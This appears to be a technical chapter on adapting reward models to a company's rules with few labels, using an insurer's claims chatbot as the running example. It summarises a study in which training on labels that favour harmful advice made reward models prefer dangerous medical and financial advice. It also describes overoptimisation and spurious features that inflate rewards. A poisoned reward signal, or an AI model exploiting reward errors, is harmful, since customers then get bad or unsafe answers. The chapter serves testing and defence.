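Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 36 points, even though it had never been trained to read criteria. All the untrained models did worse when they had to infer the criterion from a description of the situation. The insurer should therefore write "do not estimate a payout" rather than explain that it is a cautious firm in a regulated industry.

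The models were much less reliable when the instruction went against ordinary taste. Pitis and colleagues added a request for bad examples, which meant that poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that followed it would disagree with most of the ordinary labels. On one dataset, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters still agreed with 86.5% of them, compared with 88.3% before the request. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 30.9%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The insurer can easily check its own judge by running it with and without the ban on payout guesses and counting how many verdicts change on pairs where the public would like the guess.

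### Reward models trained to follow principles

By 2025, developers were training reward models specifically to apply a written standard, often called a *principle*. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. To produce the labels, four large language models scored and ranked sets of answers, and an algorithm kept the orderings that most of the models supported. Two people then checked each test ranking.

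The trained model ordered 81.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the language model it started from, 82.5% for GPT-4.1, and between 63.0% and 71.4% for three scalar reward models. GPT-4.1 was one of the four labellers, and the trained model learned from all four, so both probably scored higher because they shared the labellers' habits.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from people. They started with written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model turned each comment into yes/no statements, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The team kept a statement only if all three annotators of an answer had made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million statements to about 100,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reply "Yes" or "No" when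 given a prompt $x$, one answer $y$ and a principle $p$. The reward is

$$r(x,y,p) = \log \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,p) - \log \pi(\text{No} \mid x,y,p).$$

The model only has to generate one token, which takes under a tenth of a second. Models that write out their reasoning first took over ten seconds, which is a serious drawback in best-of-$n$ sampling.

This model scored 91.6% on a test of 487 human-labelled pairs, each about one principle. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 89.5% without seeing any principle. The gap is about ten pairs, so it could easily be noise. The test also covered qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy and clarity, so a general reward model was bound to do well. The advantage was larger on two benchmarks that mostly concern correctness (83.6% against 78.5%, and 76.3% against 68.9%).

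The model from *RewardAnything* scored only 73.5% on the same 487 pairs. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gave a model that compares two answers credit only if it was right in both orders. On another benchmark, the *RewardAnything* model was right 77.1% of the time with the better answer first and 65.1% with the better answer second. Wang and colleagues also suspect that reasoning models concentrate on correctness and neglect qualities like clarity. No published result shows how either model would handle an insurer's rules. More than half of the distinct principles in *RLBFF* were single words, which are much simpler than a rule like "may be covered, until an adjuster has inspected".

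### A rubric for the insurer

A firm with several requirements has to specify which one takes priority when they conflict. Yu and colleagues tested this on hard questions that paired a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Their model chose correctly 82.5% of the time when the principle mentioned only correctness, and 81.6% when it ranked correctness above length. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave the two equal importance. Listing several goals without ranking them could work worse than a vague request for good answers.

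A *rubric* makes the priorities explicit. It lists criteria $c_1,\dots,c_K$, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $s$ is the score on one criterion, here 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $w_k$ is its weight. The head of claims might write the following.

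| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Quotes the policy clause that applies | +3 |
| Explains the next step in the claim | +2 |
| Is under 100 words long | +1 |
| Gives a payout figure that the policy does not state | −7 |
| Promises cover before an adjuster has inspected | −7 |

Each penalty is larger than all the positive points combined, so an answer that guesses a payout always scores below one that breaks neither rule. In the flood comparison, answer A scores 6 because it quotes the clause, explains that a loss adjuster sets the amount, and is only two sentences long. Answer B scores −7 because it is long and guesses a payout.

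This rubric mostly satisfies the four requirements in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025): expert guidance, broad coverage that includes common mistakes, weights that reflect importance, and items that a judge can assess without outside knowledge. It meets the last requirement only if the prompt includes the policy, because otherwise the judge can't tell whether the policy states a figure.

Now suppose the insurer has already settled a claim, and the customer asks how much it agreed to pay. Answer C gives the £4,200 from the settlement letter and explains when the money will arrive. It scores −7 for the figure, +2 for the next step and +1 for brevity, for a total of −4. Answer D repeats the reply from the flood comparison, which does not answer her question, and scores 6.

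The head of claims can fix the figure rule in a minute by allowing figures from decisions the insurer has already sent. Answer C then scores 3, but D still scores highest, with 6, because no criterion gives points for answering the question, which everyone at the firm took for granted and nobody wrote down.

The base reward model already has preferences of this kind, so the firm could add its score to the rubric's. If the base model gives C a reward of 3.0 and D a reward of −1.0, and the rubric counts at half weight, then C totals 4.5 and D totals 2.0 under the corrected figure rule. In the flood comparison, A still correctly beats B, by 4.2 to −1.5. Alternatively, the firm could show a judge model both answers, with the rubric as guidance, and let it consider things the rubric omits. A good judge would probably choose C, but it could also accept a guess about a payout because the answer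 is friendly, so separate yes/no checks are safer for absolute rules.

Adding up points also discards information. An answer that only quotes the clause scores 3, and so does one that only explains the next step in under 100 words. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from exam marking that treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of an answer's overall quality. Criteria that sharply separate good answers from bad ones then count for more. On the harder criteria in medicine and science, this gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over a standard training method. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, which is doubtful for brevity and quoting clauses. The insurer could instead fit the five weights to its comparisons with the logistic regression described earlier, using the judge's yes/no verdicts as features.

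### Deriving the criteria from comparisons

If the head of claims isn't sure what the criteria are, a language model can propose some from the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) set out the basic procedure:

1. A language model reads the comparisons and proposes principles that would explain the choices.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, groups principles with similar meanings.
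3. The procedure keeps one principle from each group.
4. A judge model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons.
5. The procedure keeps the principles whose verdicts match the labels well.

The aim is a short list from which a judge can reconstruct the original labels. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, changed how the procedure checks and selects criteria. For each comparison, a language model proposes criteria and a judge applies them to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again. To choose a varied set $R$ from the resulting pool, the method maximises

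$$C(R) = \tfrac12 \log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^\top E\Big),$$

where each column of $E$ is the embedding of one criterion, and $\varepsilon$ sets how finely the method distinguishes them. Take embeddings of length one and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$. A single criterion gives $C = \frac12\log 3 = 0.55$. Adding an exact duplicate leaves $C$ at 0.55, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to $\frac12\log 4 = 0.69$. The method adds whichever criterion raises $C$ most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

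Xie and colleagues needed only 70 comparisons from a public dataset before their set of criteria stopped changing. They arranged the final criteria, about 60 in all, under five headings. With this rubric, a judge model with 8 billion parameters scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, while a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.20%. They contrast their 70 comparisons with the 35,700 synthetic ones that an earlier method, OpenRubrics, used for training.

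Setting the rubric's 70 comparisons against 26 million overstates how little data it needed. The judge scored about 74.4% without the rubric because of its earlier training, which the count of 70 leaves out. The rubric added 6.5 points on a benchmark of general preferences, most of which the judge had already learned. Its training would have covered less of an insurer's rules, so 70 comparisons might add more or might not be enough.

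Pitis and colleagues ran a more relevant test, with preferences that differed from the model's defaults. They wrote five profiles of imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote its own description of each user from a few of the labels, and their trained Mistral model used that description to judge 1,000 test pairs.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
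|---|---|
| No description | 52.8% |
| Description inferred from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
| Description inferred from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Description inferred from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Descriptions inferred from 32 labels gave 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave. But results varied between users, and for one, accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%. The same language model both produced the labels and inferred the descriptions from them, which must have made its task easier than working out what a claims department wants.

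Derived criteria can easily fit only the sample they came from. A criterion that a model wrote to explain one comparison will get that comparison right. Selecting criteria for variety does not remove those that fail on other comparisons, and it may even favour an odd criterion because it resembles no other. The firm should therefore propose criteria from some training comparisons and check them on others. Some useless criteria will still pass by luck, as irrelevant features do in any small sample. If 60 useless criteria were each tested on 30 fresh comparisons, about three would be right at least 20 times by chance.

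Xie and colleagues define three measures that help with this check. *Coverage* is the share of comparisons on which a criterion favours one answer, *precision* is how often it is right when it does, and *contribution* is how much accuracy the whole rubric loses without it. If "quotes the clause" favours one answer in 60 of 150 comparisons and is right in 51 of those, its coverage is 40% and its precision 85%. The head of claims should then read the remaining criteria. Someone who knows the work can reject "uses fewer commas" at a glance, but can't check the weights of a trained network this way.

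### Showing examples instead

The firm can also skip the description and put labelled comparisons into the judge's prompt. This is unreliable with small models. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) gave two 7-billion-parameter judges eight examples each. On RewardBench, one improved from 72.0% to 74.6% and the other fell from 57.9% to 50.7%.

The paper proposes using the examples to change the model's internal numbers, or *activations*, while it scores. The method works on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. It runs the model on $n$ labelled examples and records the output $z_{l,i}$ of each head $l$ at the last token of example $i$. It then averages them:

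$$\mu_l = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{l,i}.$$

A search tries different subsets of heads and favours those that lead to correct verdicts on labelled examples. To score a new answer, the method replaces the chosen heads' outputs with the stored averages, prompts the model to say whether the answer meets the criterion, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This doesn't change any weights or lengthen the prompt.

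With 12 examples for each group of tasks, the better of the two models scored 76.1% on RewardBench. With 130 it scored 77.2%, so most of the benefit came from the first 12. Asking the same question without the stored averages gave 50.1%, no better than chance. Training a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the same 130 examples gave 73.6%. The higher score with stored averages is encouraging for an organisation with few labels, but the adapter was trained for only three passes through the data and might have done better with more.

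The paper also tested whether 80 examples could correct known biases. In one test, the wrong answer was always the longer one. Used as an ordinary judge, the better model chose correctly 1.4% of the time, and steering raised this to 78.4%. However, a model that always picked the shorter answer would have scored 100%, so the test can't distinguish judging content fairly from a new bias towards brevity. The insurer would need examples in which the longer answer is right.

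The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through a vendor's interface. The authors also expect it to work best for narrow, well-specified tasks, since a few examples can't represent something as varied as mathematics. A rule against guessing payouts is narrow enough, but a whole claims manual is probably too broad.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, combine instructions and examples with a different way of scoring. They compare how likely two language models are to write the answer, one well aligned with human preferences and one less so:

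$$r = \ell_{\text{strong}} - \ell_{\text{weak}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{strong}}$ and $\ell_{\text{weak}}$ are the log-probabilities that the better-aligned and the less-aligned model assign to the answer. Both models' prompts contain the question, along with instructions and examples for its subject. The subtraction largely cancels factors that affect both log-probabilities, such as the answer's length. Suppose the strong model gives the insurer's answer A a log-probability of −60 and the weak one gives it −66, for a reward of 6. For the longer answer B, the figures are −180 and −182, for a reward of 2. Answer A gets the higher reward because the strong model raises its probability more relative to the weak model.

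Xu and colleagues used two public 7-billion-parameter models and raised the overall RewardBench score from 77.2% to 82.6% by adding instructions. Another model chose which set of instructions to use for each question. The strong model scored 50.0% when they used it as an ordinary judge with the same instructions. A small model may therefore contain useful information about preferences that its verdicts don't reflect.

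It is less clear that the content of the instructions mattered. Instructions about safety raised the safety score from 82.4% to 91.0%, but those about code and mathematics raised it to 89.9%, so most of the gain seems to have come from having some detailed guidance and examples. Using the same instructions for every question still did harm in some cases. A chatbot that Xu and colleagues trained on answers chosen with the safety instructions throughout had a win rate of 30.0% on a length-adjusted test, compared with 39.9% for no instructions and 40.7% for instructions matched to each question. The insurer should therefore apply its claims rubric only to questions about claims.

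### Supplying a grader for training

A firm can train its policy model with a rubric and a judge as the *grader*, the program that scores each answer during reinforcement learning. This requires prompts and criteria but no preference labels. *Autorubric* (2026) tried this with 402 prompts, each with about seven yes/no criteria that experts had checked. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 80% of the prompts and used a larger commercial model to judge the answers.

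The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. On the 81 validation prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and answers became a third shorter. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual ones remained unmet. This suggests that training would shorten the insurer's letters sooner than it would get the right clause into them. The same judge model scored the validation answers, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the trained model's answers.

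Yu and colleagues used even less, training a chatbot with 2,000 prompts and one written principle about refusing harmful requests gently. Afterwards, it refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered alternatives more often when it had to refuse. The insurer could easily collect 2,000 old enquiries. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a policy model may exploit gaps in a rubric or mistakes by the judge, so a rising score doesn't guarantee better answers.

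### An hour of writing or an hour of labelling

A comparison answers one yes/no question, so its label carries at most one bit of information. If staff labels are right 84% of the time, each carries only about 0.37 bits, or roughly 7 bits an hour at three minutes per comparison. Singling out one feature among 1,000 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits, or at least 27 labels, even if every pair is ideally chosen. In the same time, the head of claims could write down several rules. Pitis and colleagues similarly conjecture that there are fewer possible contexts than possible answers, and that annotators may therefore accomplish more by describing the context than by ranking more answers.

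In their experiment, the true profile beat 32 labels, by 80.3% to 76.2%. But the labels came from that profile, so the whole preference could be put into words. A real claims department may also rely on the unwritten judgement that Weller and Barkett describe, which a longer rubric won't capture.

The insurer can find out how much this matters by having the judge apply the rubric to its 150 training comparisons. If the judge disagrees with 30 of the labels, experienced staff can say in each case whether the rubric lacks a rule, the judge misapplied one, or the label was a mistake. The insurer can then add the missing rules and correct the wrong labels. If the judge keeps misapplying a clear rule, the insurer needs a different judge or a separate yes/no check. Training on labels is worth trying for the remaining pairs, where staff agree on the better answer but can't say why.

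A rubric is also easier to update to match written policy than a set of labels is. The firm can add a rule on the customer's right to complain on the day the compliance department asks for it, and change the rule when the policy changes.

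## How a reward model adapted on few labels goes wrong

An adapted reward model can go wrong in four ways. It can stay too close to the base reward model, learn a spurious feature instead of the organisation's preference, or change its scores on subjects unrelated to the organisation. It can also accurately learn a preference that harms users. Accuracy on the staff's labels can look acceptable in all four cases, so the insurer has to check for each one separately.

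### Signs of each failure

An adapted model keeps most of the base model's preferences when the labels or the training were too weak to change them. Suppose the base model ranks 90 of the insurer's 150 training comparisons correctly and the adapted model ranks 96 correctly in cross-validation. If the adapted model corrected only 8 of the 60 comparisons that the base model got wrong, it still ranks answers much as the public would, despite the modest overall gain. Accuracy on those 60 is a better sign of whether the model has adapted than accuracy on all 150.

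If the model has learned a feature that matches the labels by chance, or one that often accompanies the real preference, such as brevity, its accuracy will differ sharply between groups of comparisons. For example, a model that has learned to reward brevity might be right 85% of the time when the answer that quotes the clause is the shorter one, and 45% of the time when it is the longer one.

Training on claims letters can also change the reward model's scores on other subjects. For example, customised training made Cheng and colleagues' model less accurate on general preferences. The sign of this problem is a changed ranking on a pair of responses to which none of the firm's preferences applies. The problem matters even for a chatbot that only handles claims, because customers may raise other subjects, such as a head that still hurts after a car accident.

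A harmful preference is the hardest failure to spot. Suppose the insurer's official policy is to answer only the question the customer asked, and that this is lawful where the insurer operates. Staff therefore prefer answers that don't tell a customer whose kitchen has flooded that her cover pays for a hotel while the kitchen is unusable. Every label is then correct, and a model that learns the preference will pass any test based on staff labels. The problem shows up only if someone who acts for customers, such as a consumer adviser, compares the adapted model's top-ranked answers with the base model's and prefers the base model's.

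### Training on harmful advice

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how far training on one subject can change a reward model's preferences on others. They used two leading open reward models with 8 billion parameters each, which their developer had trained on 26 million comparisons. A language model wrote questions in eight fields, each with one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer of similar length. In one question, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor should see the child today, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush.

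Puri and Prakash labelled the harmful answer as better in 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance. They trained the reward head and a rank-32 LoRA adapter on these pairs in one pass. They then tested the reward model on 799 new pairs across all eight fields. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward model couldn't do well just by recognising the style of the training pairs.

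They also trained a control model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the label favoured the politer one. The base model had chosen the politer answer in 40% of such pairs, so it had no strong preference. The table gives the results for the model built on Meta's Llama.

| | Base model | Politeness control | Harmful medical labels | Harmful financial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice scored higher, eight fields | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
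| Average margin for sound advice | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Harmful answer scored higher, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Average margin for the sound answer, open-ended questions | 31.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

In the seven fields outside its training data, the model with harmful medical labels preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of pairs, and the one with harmful financial labels did so in 97.3%. The medical labels had the least effect on advice about relationships, at 55%. The other reward model, built on Qwen, gave similar results, with 91.5% and 95.7% across all eight fields. (The paper also gives 95.5% in place of 97.6% for the Llama model in one table, which changes nothing important.)

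The damage caused only a modest drop on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The overall score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% with the medical labels and to 79.0% with the financial ones. Both damaged models still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen model, at 77.9%, so an organisation choosing by overall score would have picked a model that prefers harmful advice. The safety score fell further, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but did not collapse. The reward models seem to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harmful answers of every kind.

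The results on the open-ended questions were similar. The two damaged Llama models preferred the harmful answer in 69% and 90% of pairs when the question was about a husband, but in 0% and 3% when it was about historical figures.

Reward models may be especially easy to reverse. Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models on the same pairs and measured which answer each model was more likely to write. Llama was more likely to write the harmful answer in 24.8% of cases before training and in 54.2% to 71.2% afterwards, depending on the data and the training method.

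### What the harmless labels changed

The control matters as much, because an organisation is far more likely to train on politeness than on dangerous medical advice. The control's harmless labels raised the preference for harmful advice from 0% to 9.5%. The rate was highest in medicine, the control's own subject, at 22.2%, and averaged 7.7% in the other seven fields. When Puri and Prakash trained all of the Llama model's weights instead of an adapter, the rate reached 19.4% overall and 40.4% in medicine.

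The geometry of the reward head shows what happened to the margin. The reward $w \cdot h$ can also be written as

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the head's weights $w$ and the answer's numbers $h$. Their lengths hardly changed in training and stayed near 1 and 145. In the base model, $\alpha$ averaged 77.9° for sound advice and 92.8° for harmful advice, which gives rewards of about 30 and −7 and hence the margin of 37. After training on politeness, the two angles differed by only 1.2°, which gives a margin of 3.

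Puri and Prakash call this narrowing *compression*, and it appeared in all eight of their training runs, regardless of the labels. Harmful labels also slightly reversed the order of the two kinds of answer, leaving harmful advice ahead by 1.0° to 1.4°.

The smaller margins are harmful because they did not all shrink in proportion. Dividing every reward by 12 would have changed no rankings, but the average margin shrank 12-fold while the standard deviation shrank only about 6-fold, from 13.3 to 2.3. The average therefore fell from 2.8 standard deviations above zero to 1.3. If the margins are roughly normal, about 9% of them should then be negative, which is close to the 9.5% observed.

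Politeness itself may not have caused this. The politer answers were also 29% longer, contained 37% more hedging words and tended to be less specific. After training, the reward model's margins on the test pairs were more closely related to hedging than before, and the harmful answers in the test hedged more than the sound ones. Part of the 9.5% may therefore come from a spurious feature such as hedging. Puri and Prakash didn't run a control with matched length and hedging, which would settle the question.

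### What an ordinary organisation can conclude

The figures of 86% and 97% illustrate the risk from tampered data and from reward models downloaded from unknown sources. They aren't a forecast for the insurer, because its staff won't knowingly label dangerous advice as better.

The control is closer to the insurer's situation. It shows that labels nobody would object to can weaken a preference the organisation took for granted. It does not show that this always happens. The experiment used one set of politeness pairs and two reward models from the same developer, most configurations had only one run, and the rise did not appear on the open-ended questions. Nor does it show that customers would receive worse advice, because nobody trained a policy model on the adapted scores.

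The insurer also has much less data. After 160 comparisons (ten updates of 16 pairs each), the Llama model trained on harmful medical labels preferred harmful advice in 8.1% of pairs, and the one trained on harmful financial labels did so in 3.3%. The average margin for sound advice had already dropped from 37 to 8 or 9. One pass through the insurer's 150 comparisons is therefore unlikely to reverse the model's preferences about harm, but several passes would shift them further.

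Compression can matter even where no ranking changes. In policy training, making the reward 12 times smaller makes the drift penalty count 12 times as much relative to the reward, unless the firm adjusts $\beta$. If the firm adds the reward model's score to a rubric total, the score would also have almost no effect on the result. Rescaling the adapted rewards to match the base model's spread on ordinary pairs fixes both problems, but it doesn't restore any rankings that have changed.

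The insurer can test directly whether adaptation has made the model less safe. It could collect 100 pairs of answers, one sound and one harmful, on subjects its customers might raise, such as injuries, water near electrics and debt, and score them with the base and adapted models. If both rank all 100 pairs correctly, the adapted model probably prefers the harmful answer in fewer than 3% of such pairs. If the adapted model gets nine wrong, the insurer should train it for fewer updates or mix public comparisons into the training data, then test again.

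### How selection exploits errors

Even a reward model without any of these faults makes some errors. Choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers the model has scored too high, so the score overstates how good the chosen answer is.

Suppose the true quality $X$ of the insurer's drafts is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is $S = X + Z$, where the error $Z$ is independent of $X$ and has the same distribution. This isn't an unusually bad reward model, since it ranks

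$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arcsin\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} = 75\%$$

of pairs correctly. The reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and the largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. With best-of-16 sampling, the chosen answer's reward therefore averages $1.77 \times \sqrt2 = 2.50$.

A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the true quality of an answer with reward $s$. When both averages are zero, it is

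$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The insurer appears to gain 2.50 standard deviations of quality but gains only 1.25. A perfect reward model would gain 1.77 from the same 16 drafts. The noisy one would need about 100 drafts to match that.

In this example, more drafts always raise true quality, though by less than they raise the reward. True quality can fall only if the errors are of a different kind, such as rare and very large ones. Suppose that 2% of drafts quote a whole page of irrelevant clauses and have a true quality of −2. The adapted model has learned to reward quotation, so it scores these drafts above all others.

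| Drafts | Chance that the chosen answer is a page of clauses | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.52 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.35 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.00 |

The average reward rises with every extra draft, but beyond about eight drafts customers get worse answers, a failure called *overoptimisation*. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the cause, because only about six of the 300 answers in a test set of 150 comparisons would be pages of clauses. Misjudging all six would lower accuracy by at most 4 points, well within the test's margin of error.

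### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true quality in a simulation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to choose or train answers, and checked the results with the large model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain in true quality followed

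$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the drift (the KL divergence) from the policy model's ordinary answers. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the weight of the drift penalty.) The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so a reward model with the same $\alpha$ and half the $\beta$ has twice the peak. The formula was chosen from results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt and correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$, and the decline is slower.

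More comparisons raised true quality and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, which contradicted some of the researchers' other internal findings. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes through the same data didn't.

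The threshold of 2,000 comparisons, which would rule out the insurer's project, doesn't apply here. It comes from reward models that started as language models with no training in scoring answers, so the comparisons had to teach them everything about preferences. A base reward model already has most of that knowledge. Puri and Prakash's unwelcome results show that 1,000 comparisons can change such a model a lot.

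Later work replaced the missing formula with a slow logarithmic one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the allowed drift (the square of $d$ above), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit any given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

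To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels and recorded the highest true quality each reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$, so this test hardly separates the two logarithmic forms. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

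The curve shows no sudden change at 2,000 comparisons. But it can't show how useful 600 comparisons are, because its starting level could take any value. These proxies also started from language models, and humans labelled none of the data.

If the bound is a fair guide for small datasets, extra labels alone do little to reduce overoptimisation. With $p = 1$, going from 150 comparisons to 1,500 raises the limit on quality by only 18%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed drift should grow in line with $\log M$. In best-of-$n$ sampling, drift is roughly $\log n - 1$, so twice as many labels justify about twice as many drafts. The theory doesn't give the constant, so the insurer can't use it to decide how many drafts to start with.

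### Limiting how far the policy model moves

The simplest remedy is to optimise less, by drawing fewer drafts or penalising drift more heavily in policy training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any amount of drift, true quality was the same with or without it. The penalty could therefore keep the policy model from drifting past the point where true quality peaked, but it didn't raise that peak. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

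The insurer has no large reward model to locate the peak with, so its staff have to look for it themselves. They could do a blind comparison of answers chosen by best-of-4 and best-of-16 sampling for the same 50 enquiries. If they prefer the best-of-16 answers at least 33 times, 16 drafts are very probably better than four. Otherwise, the insurer should keep to four, which also cost less to generate.

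This test exposes rare errors much better than random comparisons do. In the example with pages of irrelevant clauses, about 14 of the 50 answers, each chosen from 16 drafts, would have the fault, and it would be obvious. The staff's choices can then serve as new training labels. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same drift over $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels in each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain from reinforcement learning. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. The extra gain comes from correcting errors that appear as the policy model moves away from its training data, but ordinary noise remains.

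Training a policy model directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied models trained this way and found that the same formula fitted the rise and decline in their performance. Correcting for answer length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

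### Ensembles and uncertain rewards

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores the organisation combines. Averaging the scores helps to the extent that the models' errors differ. In the best-of-16 example, five models with fully independent errors would raise the true gain from 1.25 to 1.61. If half of each model's error variance were common to all five, the gain would be 1.40, and if they all made the same errors, it would stay at 1.25. With LoRA, an ensemble takes little compute, because the insurer can train five small adapters on one base reward model. But all five would share the same base and the same 150 labels, so they would share many errors.

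Reward models trained on the same data with the same settings still score answers differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten such models, and their scores for a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Much of this came from some models scoring everything higher, which doesn't affect how a model ranks answers. The variance of the difference between two answers' scores averaged 2.37 for ordinary chat and only 0.09 for reasoning questions.

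The insurer can use this disagreement to mark down uncertain scores. One common rule ranks answers by the ensemble's average score minus its standard deviation. Suppose draft A averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and draft B averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule gives A 1.0 and B 1.5, so the insurer sends B.

Banerjee and colleagues build uncertainty into policy training instead. They ask which small update is least likely to leave the policy model worse than it was before. If the reward errors are normal and independent, with known variances $\sigma_i^2$, the best change in the probability of answer $i$ is proportional to

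$$\frac{r_i - \lambda}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_j r_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

If a draft C is added with a reward of 1.0 and the same standard deviation as B, then $\lambda = 1.55$, and the changes in probability for A, B and C are in the ratio 0.36 to 1.82 to −2.18. Training raises the probability of B about five times as much as that of A, although A has the higher reward.

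In a simulated choice between three answers, this approach reduced the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one from 39% to 0.15%. The example favours the method, because the worst answer also had the most uncertain reward and the method was given the true variances. Banerjee and colleagues also report more robust results with language models.

A penalty of this kind cannot correct an error that the whole ensemble shares. If all five adapters have learned from the same 150 comparisons that short answers are better, they will give a short but useless letter a high score with hardly any disagreement. The penalty may also work against the insurer's less common rules. The adapters will probably disagree most where they saw the fewest labels, so lowering the scores of uncertain answers could shift the choice back towards what the public prefers.

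### Finding a spurious feature by editing answers

An organisation can look for shared errors without new labels by changing one property of an answer and scoring it again. The insurer could add three sentences that add no information to 20 good answers, and remove the quoted clause from another 20 without changing their length. If the padding lowers the average reward by 2.0 and the missing clause lowers it by 0.3, the adapted model's scores depend much more on brevity than on the quoted clause.

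*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for properties to test. A language model trained for this reads two answers and suggests why a reward model scored one higher. Another model then adds the suggested property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. Only 38% to 48% of suggestions passed, depending on the models involved, while two random changes in reward would pass about 25% of the time. The suggestions are useful leads, but each needs checking.

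For one reward model, the search turned up six properties that could raise the score without improving the answer:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating details from the user's question
- mentioning uses that nobody asked about
- overconfident wording
- precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

Two of these resemble the insurer's own problems. The estimate of £3,000 to £5,000 in the flood comparison looks precise, and "is covered" is more confident than "may be covered".

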